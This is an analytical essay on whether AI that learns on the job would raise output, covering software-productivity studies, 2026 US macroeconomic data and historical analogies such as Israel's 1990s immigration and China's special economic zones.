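Patel and Sutskever regard on-the-job learning as the main thing present models lack. In a thread reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel says he thinks large companies have been slow to transform their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are stodgy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI developers pay a chain of suppliers to build environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or Excel, although people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. He argues that the rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

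The second argument leaves out the fact that copying spreads the cost of pre-training. A developer has to teach a model Excel only once, however many copies then use it, whereas every human office worker has to learn it separately. Pre-training a skill that millions of copies will need may therefore be worth the cost even if each copy could learn it unaided.

Some people expect long contexts, fast reading and frequent new models to provide nearly all the benefit of learning on the job. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* gives this view some support, since its agents learned much the same things whether the lessons were stored in the context or the weights. Others expect that models will soon learn by updating their weights anyway. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel and Sutskever with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was more hopeful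 in August 2025. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that models have an enormous memory in their weights and another in their context but no way to move information between them, and argues that recent research may be close to providing one.

New model releases cannot supply knowledge that exists only inside one workplace, so the case for doing without weight updates depends on notes. A full record worked well over tens of tasks, but condensing it into notes often lost much of its value. None of the experiments with a fresh-start comparison ran for more than a hundred tasks in a row. Developers may be able to get more from notes by training models in the general skill of using them, while leaving the particular facts in the notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use the experience they have kept.

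If each copy needed its own private weights instead, the memory they take up would also make copies scarcer.

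## What deployed AI has done to firms and national output so far

No firm can yet deploy an AI of the kind Sutskever described. Today's systems retain little of what they encounter on the job and mostly do computer work, and people still choose the work and take responsibility for it. Data on these systems can show how widely firms use AI and how much the tasks left to people limit its effects, but not what would happen if AI could learn those tasks too. The most detailed data come from software, where firms adopted AI early and nearly every step between writing code and releasing a program leaves a record.

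### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer. A pull request is a packaged change to a program that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

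The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and merged requests per engineer rose by a factor of 2.31. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. A developer's output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up over months of use.

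The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start and the early starters were already much more productive than the rest. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods range from 14 to 42 percent, and the lowest are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The researchers think the methods behind those low estimates understate an effect that grows with use.

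Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show whether the new code was worth writing.

The company's developers also submitted 3.1 times as many requests for review as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The table takes a company that used to handle 100 requests and applies the shares that He and colleagues report.

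| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more requests than before, but nine times as many requests also went through without a human comment. The company did not reverse changes more often, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. Both are decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but neither measure would detect an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. If Catalini and colleagues are right that an AI checker tends to miss the same mistakes as an AI writer, the damage would probably be of this kind and appear slowly.

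By April 2026 the company was spending 856 dollars a month per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, up from 42 dollars the previous July. That was about 19 dollars per request. The monthly spending is small next to an engineer's pay, and at 01.me's prices it would cover about three fifths of the cost of running one agent full-time on Claude Opus 4.6.

He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company put no limit on AI spending and was unusually keen on the technology. But other companies also struggle to check AI-assisted code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted requests are outpacing human reviewers across organisations, and that developers disagree about how to respond. Some want a person to stay accountable at every step, while the software company StrongDM instructs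 its agents that humans must not review the code.

### From writing code to people using it

A merged change doesn't benefit customers until someone releases it and people use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows work through these later stages, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It studies three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone.

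They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. A control group from the same year would have been unreliable because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the average change several months after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All three generations |
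|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228 percent | +741 percent | +1,630 percent |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36 percent | +109 percent | +180 percent |
| Pull requests | +11 percent | +65 percent | +150 percent |
| Projects worked on | +14 percent | +26 percent | +50 percent |
| Releases | +10 percent | +20 percent | +30 percent |

Developers tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which could produce a rise like this even if the AI didn't help. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison for two tools that contain no AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for agents working alongside the developer.

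The 30 percent figure for releases is less solid than the figures above. It includes no effect from agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases and Demirer and colleagues could not isolate their contribution. Releases may also contain more than they used to, which a count would miss. But most developers in the sample had published no releases before adopting AI, so the estimate excludes them. Among the rest, adopters of Claude Code published 29 percent more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex and of GitHub's own agent showed almost no change.

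Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which fits the weak-link explanation. They call the estimate suggestive, and it comes from a very simple model fitted only to the autocomplete results. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72 percent but commits by only 34 percent, because they can prepare a whole request themselves. The bottleneck then moves to human reviewers, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

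The gain shrinks again when the software reaches customers. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. But in all four, new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than new apps did before, as measured by downloads or ratings, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or customers have not found them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies buy from one another or write for themselves. They cite a finding that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

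The effect on the whole economy would be small even if customers valued every extra program as much as the old ones. Jones puts software at about 2 percent of American GDP, so 30 percent more software would add about 0.6 percent to GDP.

Some earlier studies found much smaller gains for programmers, or none. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research that estimated that AI had raised coding output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, with all of the gain among experienced programmers. In one experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI. He and colleagues, who found similar gains for junior and senior engineers, suggest that short studies measure only the initial gain of about 12 percent. The tools have also improved a great deal since 2024.

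The two large studies differ on why the effect grows over time. At the software company, output rose with each developer's accumulated use, which suggests that people were learning to work with the tools. Demirer et al. attribute most of the growth in their data to better models. He et al. could not separate the two causes, because when they tested for the effect of a model release in a month that had none, they found an effect as large as for the real releases. In either case, the developers or the AI companies did the learning, and the AI learned little from its own experience on the job.

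### Adoption and profit outside software

In a review for the Federal Reserve, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that American firms are adopting AI rapidly, but that most still use it lightly or not at all. Surveys that only count adopters can hide this, because a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as a firm where AI writes nine tenths of the code. The count can also jump if a survey broadens its question from whether firms use AI to make their products to whether they use it for anything.

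AI has had little visible effect on profits so far. The Indian Express' *'Zero financial payoff outside tech'* reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found flat profit margins and revenue per worker in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, excluding seven technology giants. Slok concludes that AI has brought no financial gain outside the technology industry.

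His figures aren't enough to support that conclusion. If all the firms in an industry adopt AI, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, leaving both margins and revenue per worker unchanged. An average over 493 companies, most of which presumably use AI lightly, would also hide large gains at a few of them. A boom in output per worker across the whole group would be hard to reconcile with his figures, but nobody claims that one has happened.

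A European Investment Bank study, reported in Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, found that firms that adopted AI raised their labour productivity, and that medium-sized and large firms benefited more than small ones. Part of the gain came alongside extra capital investment. New equipment can raise productivity by itself, so AI may not account for the whole gain, but firms may also need that equipment for AI to be of much use.

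### Jobs and pay

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. Official figures for September also show no sign of mass replacement of workers. Job openings stood at 7.5 million, slightly up on August, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

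National totals could miss serious harm to a small group. Suppose the occupations most exposed to AI employ a tenth of all workers, a tenth of those workers are under 25, and a fifth of the young workers' jobs disappear. Total employment would then fall by only 0.2 percent. Researchers who found such a loss would still have to show that AI caused it. When employers cut back on hiring for any reason, such as higher interest rates, people looking for a first job suffer most. Comparing young people in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firms would rule out some of these other causes, but not a slump that hit the exposed occupations.

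The software company evidently did not respond to higher output per developer by using fewer developers. Its pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level in total and 2.09 times per active developer, so about 50% more people must have been submitting code. Some of them were managers who had gone back to programming, and the company may have been growing anyway.

Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The series covers only nonfarm businesses, so it is not comparable with the 60 percent in Anthropic's simulation.) Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1 percent while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0 percent. In theory, workers' share falls when copies replace workers, but AI probably does too little work to explain much of this fall. Even in the modest scenario of Korinek and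 colleagues, where people do about three times as much work with AI in 2030 as in mid-2026, AI lowers workers' share by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Spending on data centres and gains from using AI

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau, which compiles the official accounts, had first estimated 3.4 percent a month earlier. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year; growth over the three months was about 1.1 percent. Growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, and was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

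AI can raise these figures in two ways. Building a data centre adds to GDP while the work is going on, even if nobody ever uses the building. Using AI adds to GDP only if firms produce more with the people and equipment they have. So far, the spending is much easier to see than the gains from use. On the first estimate, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Business spending on all equipment grew at a rate of 21.8 percent (The Standard, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*, 2026).

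These rates exaggerate what the spending adds to American output, because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends 100 million dollars on a data centre, including 70 million on imported chips, investment rises by 100 million, imports rise by 70 million, and GDP rises by 30 million. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the whole build-out through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Both figures are gains in the level of GDP since the boom began, so they can account for only a small part of GDP growth over that period.

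Some of the extra demand also displaces other spending. Furman notes that the economy was already near full employment, so the boom pushed up interest rates and discouraged investment elsewhere. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. If the AI build-out stopped and the gains in share prices vanished, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained, only faster, according to Furman's model, which he warns is not definitive.

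In the simulation, the boom also lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Construction and shareholder spending could therefore be offsetting similar-sized job losses caused by AI use, which makes the small effects on employment harder to interpret.

The revenue of AI companies is a poor measure of the gains from using AI. Carollo and colleagues note that these companies now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But the $856 a month that the software company spent per developer was revenue for Anthropic and a cost for its customer. GDP rises only if the customer then sells more or needs less of something else.

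Gains from using AI should show up in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. According to the Tribune, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published that figure before GDP was revised up, so the figure may be revised up too. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, and is now about 5 percent above the old trend.

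Carollo and colleagues think this pickup probably has causes older than generative AI, and the timing supports them. The period of faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Growth over the latest year was 2.1 percent, no higher than the average for the period, although firms were using far more AI by then.

The approximation in Anthropic's simulation gives an idea of how much to expect. With its mid-2026 figures for AI use (10 percent of the work in 14 percent of tasks) and the 35 percent gain of its modest scenario, total factor productivity would be higher by

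$0.6 \times 0.14 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 \approx 0.0025,$

or a quarter of 1 percent. Firms would add some capital in response, which might double the effect on output. That is still at most about a tenth of the 5 percent, spread over several years. The statisticians recently raised their estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at an annual rate, which by itself moved the level by nearly 0.2 percent. An effect from AI of the expected size would be lost among such revisions. Furman thinks he can see a small gain from AI in the data "if you squint", but he calls the signs debatable.

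### Two readings of a small effect

Slok thinks AI changes little. He argues that business depends mostly on judgement and that AI does not understand trust, accountability or unwritten rules. Delo summarises a more formal argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that the national gain depends on how much of the country's work AI can improve and how much it saves on that work, both of which may be modest. The app store results are consistent with this, since developers supplied more apps but customers did not use more.

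The change may instead be just beginning. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, when a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way. He and colleagues make a similar comparison with the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which paid off only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because firms bear the cost of reorganising before they see the benefit. The software company went through something similar in ten months. Its output hardly changed when the target was announced, and doubled only after developers had practised with the tools and AI had taken over much of the reviewing.

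The comparison with computers is weak evidence on its own, because computers succeeded, and people remember the sceptics who were wrong about them better than the sceptics who were right about other technologies. As Delo points out, a slow response shows neither that a technology has failed nor that a leap is coming. The boom that Smith describes was also temporary, a break in a long period of slow productivity growth.

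National figures can't yet be used to choose between the two readings, because both roughly fit what has happened. When people do 1.4 percent of their work with AI, even a large improvement in that work barely registers in GDP. The software studies are more informative. If the main estimate is right, AI raised the amount of merged work at a real company by about half, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI changes little wherever firms use it. But most of the gain in writing code is lost before a release reaches a customer, so running many more copies of today's systems would probably not produce a boom.

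An AI that learned on the job might remove some of these obstacles, though not the limit on how much time customers have to try new apps. At the software company, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the difference. But old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which developers learn over months of working with it. A copy that learned as people do could learn them too, and it might become good enough at reviewing that firms could safely let it do more of the checking.

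## Past and present evidence on unequal growth

A few countries have quickly gained many capable workers, though none has been able to copy its workers. Israel is probably the best-studied case. More than 710,000 people from the former Soviet Union settled there between 1990 and 1997, after the Soviet government lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration.

### Israel's 57,000 extra engineers

Russian immigration raised Israel's working-age population by 15 percent, with over half of that increase in the first two years. *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* (Cohen and Hsieh, 2000) uses the episode to test ordinary growth theory. With a labour exponent of 0.7 in the production function and a fixed stock of machines, 15 percent more workers should raise output by about 10 percent and lower the wage by about 4 percent. The return on each machine should also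 rise, leading firms to buy more until output is up by the full 15 percent and the wage is back where it started.

Israel went through roughly this sequence. Real wages of native Jewish men fell by 5.3 percent between 1989 and 1991, after growing by about 7 percent a year in the 1980s. Firms raised yearly investment in machinery and equipment from 11 percent of the existing stock in 1989 to 19 percent in 1994. By 1997 productivity-adjusted wages and the return on capital had both recovered, so the economy took about seven years to equip 15 percent more workers.

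Cohen and Hsieh's headline figure, a 20 percent fall in "effective" wages, sounds much worse than the fall in actual pay. They divide pay by an index of technology that rose about 14 percent in the same two years, so most of the 20 percent reflects raises that workers did not receive. When they simulate the migration alone, wages initially drop by almost 8 percent. They have to add the swings in productivity to match the data, and those swings may have had other causes.

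Other economists have looked for losses in particular occupations. Friedberg (2001), in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, found that native wages grew more slowly in occupations that employed more migrants. But conditions in each occupation also influenced which ones migrants entered. When Friedberg used the migrants' jobs in the Soviet Union to correct for this, she found no harm to natives. Cohen and Hsieh distrust the correction because the migrants' old jobs hardly predicted their new ones. *The dynamic impact of immigration on natives' labor market outcomes* (2011) estimates that a 10 percent rise in the share of immigrants lowers native wages by 1 to 3 percent, and that the effect disappears after four to seven years, which is about as long as capital took to catch up.

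According to a simulation in *The macroeconomic effects of immigration*, immigration considerably raised Israel's output and investment but lowered real wages, and owners of capital benefited most. Owners of capital also receive most of the extra output in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

The migrants were skilled, but they did not become fully productive at once. Those who arrived by 1993 included 57,000 engineers and 12,000 doctors, while Israel had 30,000 engineers and 15,000 doctors in 1989. Yet in 1990 more than half of the migrants with jobs worked in manufacturing, construction or unskilled manual labour, and 41 percent still did in 1997. According to VoxEU, highly skilled migrants' wages grew by 8 percent a year in their first decade, as they gained local experience and changed occupations. Cohen Goldner, Eckstein and Weiss (2012), in *Immigration and Labor Market Mobility in Israel,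 1990 to 2009*, think this gradual progress is one reason why natives lost so little in the long run, along with the inflow of foreign capital. AI copies that pooled their learning would have to go through this process only once, so skilled human workers would have much less time to adjust.

The capital stock might catch up with a workforce of AI copies faster than it did with migrants, because migrants spend most of what they earn. As migrants arrived in Israel in 1991 and 1992, the country had a boom in housing as well as machinery. After paying for a copy's computers and electricity, its owner can reinvest the rest of what it earns.

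However, arrivals in Israel soon slowed. They added 4.7 percent to the labour force in 1990, 3.6 percent in 1991, and no more than 1.5 percent in any later year, so investment had time to catch up. In the earlier example of 100 people working alongside copies that double every year, the step from 8 copies to 16 expands the workforce proportionally by about as much as Israel's first two years combined, but the next three steps add 16, 32 and 64 copies. Capital would fall further behind each year until the doubling stopped.

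Israel also borrowed most of the money for its machines. Its current-account deficit, which is roughly what a country borrows from abroad in a year, grew by 8 percentage points of GDP between 1989 and 1996. The same increase in the United States would be about $2.5 trillion a year. Lenders could finance Israel's boom far more easily than a boom of that size.

### Chinese cities with their own rules

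Israel's case involved extra workers under one set of laws. The best evidence on different laws within one country comes from China, which opened special economic zones in four coastal cities in 1980. Firms there paid lower taxes and could take foreign investment, while planners still ran most of the Chinese economy.

Shenzhen, the famous success, grew about 21 percent a year from 1980 to 2019 according to official figures, a rate no country has sustained for so long. Its population rose over that period from about 300,000 to more than 13 million, or roughly 10 percent a year, which accounts for about half of the growth. Shenzhen's firms could bring in workers almost as fast as they could build factories, so the city is in some ways a closer parallel to copyable labour than Israel is. But the workers came from the rest of China, and a whole country could not supply all its cities this way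 at once without another source of workers, such as copies of an AI.

Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2016), in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, used differences in when cities received special economic zones between 1988 and 2010 to estimate the zones' effects. They estimate that a national-level zone raised a city's output by about 20 percent on average, mainly through more investment in physical capital. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is a lot for a city but far below a growth explosion. Nearby cities tended to gain as well. Wang (2013), in *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones*, found smaller benefits in zones created later. Part of a zone's advantage may come from having better rules than other places, and that part shrinks as others adopt them. The government may also have chosen the most promising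 cities first.

These studies come closer than any comparison of countries to testing Sutskever's remark about friendlier rules, since the cities shared a currency, a language and a national government. They suggest that friendlier rules raise the level of output and speed up growth for some years. They are less informative about AI, because the zones worked by attracting factories, which add to output where they stand, whereas a firm in one country can use AI copies that run on computers in another. A country could therefore attract data centres with cheap power and quick permits while its own hospitals and banks hardly used AI, or deploy AI everywhere and own no data centres.

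### The fastest catch-up and the longest divergence

Between 1950 and the mid-2000s, only thirteen economies averaged growth of 7 percent or more a year for 25 years straight. China grew around 10 percent a year for three decades, which multiplied its output about seventeenfold. Nearly all of the thirteen were catching up with richer economies.

Small countries have occasionally grown faster. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, grew by more than 30 percent in four of the five years from 2020 to 2024, after foreign companies began pumping oil off its coast. That is above the threshold for explosive growth, but the capital, expertise and customers all came from abroad, and the world as a whole has no outside source of these.

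Even the fastest growth on record in a large economy is only about a third of the threshold for explosive growth. But the countries that grew fastest had to educate every new worker and move millions of people off farms. Copies of an AI that learns as well as people do would remove that constraint, though growth would still be limited by how quickly buildings, power stations and chip factories could be built.

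Past growth also gives reason to doubt that the leader in a technology will grow fastest. The fastest growth has been in poor countries, which used what others had invented. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* notes that catch-up growth has strengthened since the late 1980s and that countries' incomes have been converging since 2000. AI would have to overcome that trend before it could make incomes diverge.

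Growth has diverged between countries before. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), says that in 1800 most countries were poor and life expectancy was below 40, with "almost no income gap" between regions. By 1900 people in the industrial countries had far higher incomes and longer lives. The article's account of 1800 is too simple, because Britain and the Netherlands were probably already well ahead of most of Asia, but the gap did widen enormously afterwards.

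The income gap between rich and poor countries widened slowly, through small differences in growth. If one country grows 1 percentage point faster than another for a century, the ratio of its income to the other's is multiplied by 2.7. If AI made the difference 10 points, the same gap would open in about ten years, leaving the slower country a tenth of the time to respond.

The Industrial Revolution showed that a technology can be on sale for generations without closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British spinning machines were profitable in Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap, but not where labour cost much less. For the same reason, a 50,000-dollar robot makes sense in Seattle but not in Lilongwe. Many of the countries that fell behind were also colonies, with little say over their own tariffs or schools. AI software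 needs no shipping and can run on a phone, so the use of AI copies for office work might spread much faster than steam power did, though robots would face more of the old obstacles.

### Where the computers, the money and the users are

The United States dominates the production of AI, but not its use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, compiles most of the figures in the next table. The last row gives Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and by EFE in *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

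| Measure | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity, May 2025 | about 74 percent | about 26 percent |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | 109 billion dollars | China 9 billion |
| Large AI systems built by 2024 | 154 | 177 |
| Share of ChatGPT traffic, November 2025 | 19 percent | 81 percent |
| Working-age people who use generative AI, mid-2026 | 33.0 percent | United Arab Emirates 73.3, Singapore 64.3, world 18.8 |

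The figures in the top rows are incomplete. The share of computing capacity comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI clusters. The investment figure excludes government spending, and the Council cites an estimate that Chinese public spending on AI would reach $56 billion in 2025. A lead in money also doesn't produce an equal lead in quality. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and that the best model from Israel, which ranked last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the American frontier.

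Microsoft estimates what share of working-age people use AI in each of 147 economies from records of activity on its own products, adjusted for differences in device access (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). Coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft plans to count more AI services in its next report, which will probably raise China's figure (ETN, *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*).

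In report after report, Microsoft (2026) warns that the gap between the rich "Global North" and the poorer "Global South" is widening.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 percent | 14.1 percent | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent | 12.1 | 1.79 |
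| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 percent | 16.2 percent | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Over the period, use rose by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. When two groups grow at almost the same rate from different starting points, the gap between them widens, but it will eventually shrink when the leading group runs out of new users. These figures are at least as consistent with the South following the same path a few years later as with a lasting split.

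The averages also hide how little the poorest countries use AI. The Council cites an estimate that middle-income economies accounted for half of global AI use in 2024 and low-income economies for less than 1 percent. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OECD, finds that the share of people using ChatGPT is about ten times as high in rich countries as in the poorest, where it is close to zero.

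### What the official estimates say

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, but it does not estimate one. The published forecasts it lists for AI's effect on GDP range from about 1 percent to 45 percent. Nearly all of them cover either the United States or the whole world, so they can't show how far countries' economies would diverge. The 45 percent figure, from Hanson, is a yearly growth rate, while other forecasts on the list are for a one-off rise in output. The Council also sets aside AI that could do everything people do, the kind Sutskever was talking about.

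The Council works for the president, and its paper favors his policies. A section called "The Trump Revolution" credits his tax law, trade deals and deregulation with laying the groundwork for American dominance, and Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reported the paper as a case for those policies. The paper's comparison of the G7 with Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is particularly weak. The Council finds it unsurprising that Pax Silica members grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from late 2022 to late 2025, while the G7 countries averaged 1.1 percent. But the partnership began in December 2025, after the growth had taken place, and the United States and Japan belong to both groups.

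UNDP has an interest too, since it runs development programmes and recommends more public investment of the kind it supports. Its article describes how prepared countries are. For example, a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. Incomes in Singapore are already almost two hundred times those in Afghanistan. These are good reasons to expect slow adoption in poor countries, but UNDP does not estimate how much growth they would lose.

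The OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do offer numbers. The OECD's method, as Chaar and colleagues describe it, multiplies how much AI saves on a task, the share of work it can do, and the share of that work for which firms use it, much like the approximation in Anthropic's simulation. Suppose AI saves 30 percent wherever firms use it. In a rich country where AI can do 40 percent of the work and firms use it for 40 percent of that, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4.8 percent. In a poor country where AI can do only 20 percent of the work because more of it is farming, and firms use it for 10 percent of that, productivity rises by 0.6 percent. The rich country's gain is eight times as large because AI can do twice the share of work there and firms use it for four times the share of that work.

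The OECD researchers model slow AI adoption on electricity, medium adoption on computers and fast adoption on mobile phones. In their medium case, Italy and Japan gain about half as much as the United States. Countries short of skills and infrastructure gain between 0.05 and 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over the next decade. The IMF's economists link future adoption to an index of how prepared each country is and adjust for differences in industry. They estimate that AI would add roughly half as much to productivity growth in low-income countries as in advanced ones. Chaar and colleagues suspect that this is too hopeful, because a village without electricity cannot adopt AI at all.

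All these effects are small compared with the gaps that already exist. If AI added 1 percentage point a year to growth in rich countries and half a point in poor ones, incomes would move about 5 percent further apart in ten years. Output per person in low-income countries is already less than a fiftieth of the level in rich countries. A poor country that was growing 2 points faster than the rich ones would keep catching up, but more slowly. But these forecasts assume that AI spreads as a tool, like the computer. If it became a supply of workers instead, there would be no past adoption curve to base forecasts on, and a delay could cost as much as in Latham-Proença's model.

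### Whether friendlier rules already predict faster adoption

As far as the Microsoft data can show, differences in AI regulation don't explain why AI use varies between countries. Ireland, France, Sweden, Denmark and Finland all come under the European Union's AI Act, yet the share of people using AI ranges from 30.6 percent in Finland to 49.9 percent in Ireland. The United States, whose government is trying to remove AI rules, ranks 21st at 33.0 percent. South Korea is among the countries that have moved up fastest, gaining 3.5 points in one quarter. Microsoft attributes the rise of Asian countries partly to improvements in how well models handle Asian languages, a cause unrelated to regulation.

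A comparison like this can't isolate the effect of rules. Misra and colleagues find that AI use rises strongly with GDP, and richer countries also tend to have better schools, more reliable electricity and more office work. According to the Center for Global Development, 93 percent of people in high-income countries have internet access, compared with 27 percent in low-income countries, where a fixed broadband connection costs 31 percent of an average monthly income. Even a large effect of AI law would be hard to detect among differences of that size. The two leaders, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, are small, very rich and have governments that actively promote AI, so their success could have several causes.

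People also mean different things by friendly rules. The Council of Economic Advisers means fewer rules, and estimates that the Trump administration's deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. That estimate comes from its own earlier work and covers rules throughout the economy, most of which have little to do with AI. The IMF's index scores a country higher for a well-developed legal framework, and Chaar and colleagues count an underdeveloped one among the obstacles to adoption. A bank may hesitate to use AI because a law forbids it, but it may also hesitate because no law establishes who pays when the AI makes a mistake, in which case a new rule would speed up adoption.

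The measure is a poor fit for Sutskever's claim because it counts an adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe as a user, and no country's rules do much to prevent that. Rules will matter more for whether a copy may prescribe drugs, approve loans or sign off on a building, and there are almost no international figures on that kind of use. The lack of a pattern so far is therefore weak evidence against him. Comparing similar places that changed their AI laws at different times, as Chinese cities received their zones at different times, would give better evidence, but most of these laws are still too new for that.

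### Gains for users and profits for owners

A country can benefit from AI without building it, just as most countries have air travel without ever having made an aircraft engine. More than four fifths of ChatGPT's traffic comes from outside the United States, and competition between developers with similar models should keep prices down, as Sutskever expected. People in poorer countries already use AI relatively more for studying and learning new skills, according to EFE. They may also be able to skip a stage of technology, as they did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline. But Chaar and colleagues find that this kind of leap happened in communications and not in advanced factory automation, so mobile phones are a better precedent for chatbots than for robots.

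One worry is that poor countries could lose the work they export. Bangladesh makes clothes, and India and the Philippines run call centres, largely because their wages are lower. The Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could eliminate as many as 60 percent of the jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. If a copy of the AI could do a call-centre job for less than a worker in Manila, companies would have no reason to send the work abroad.

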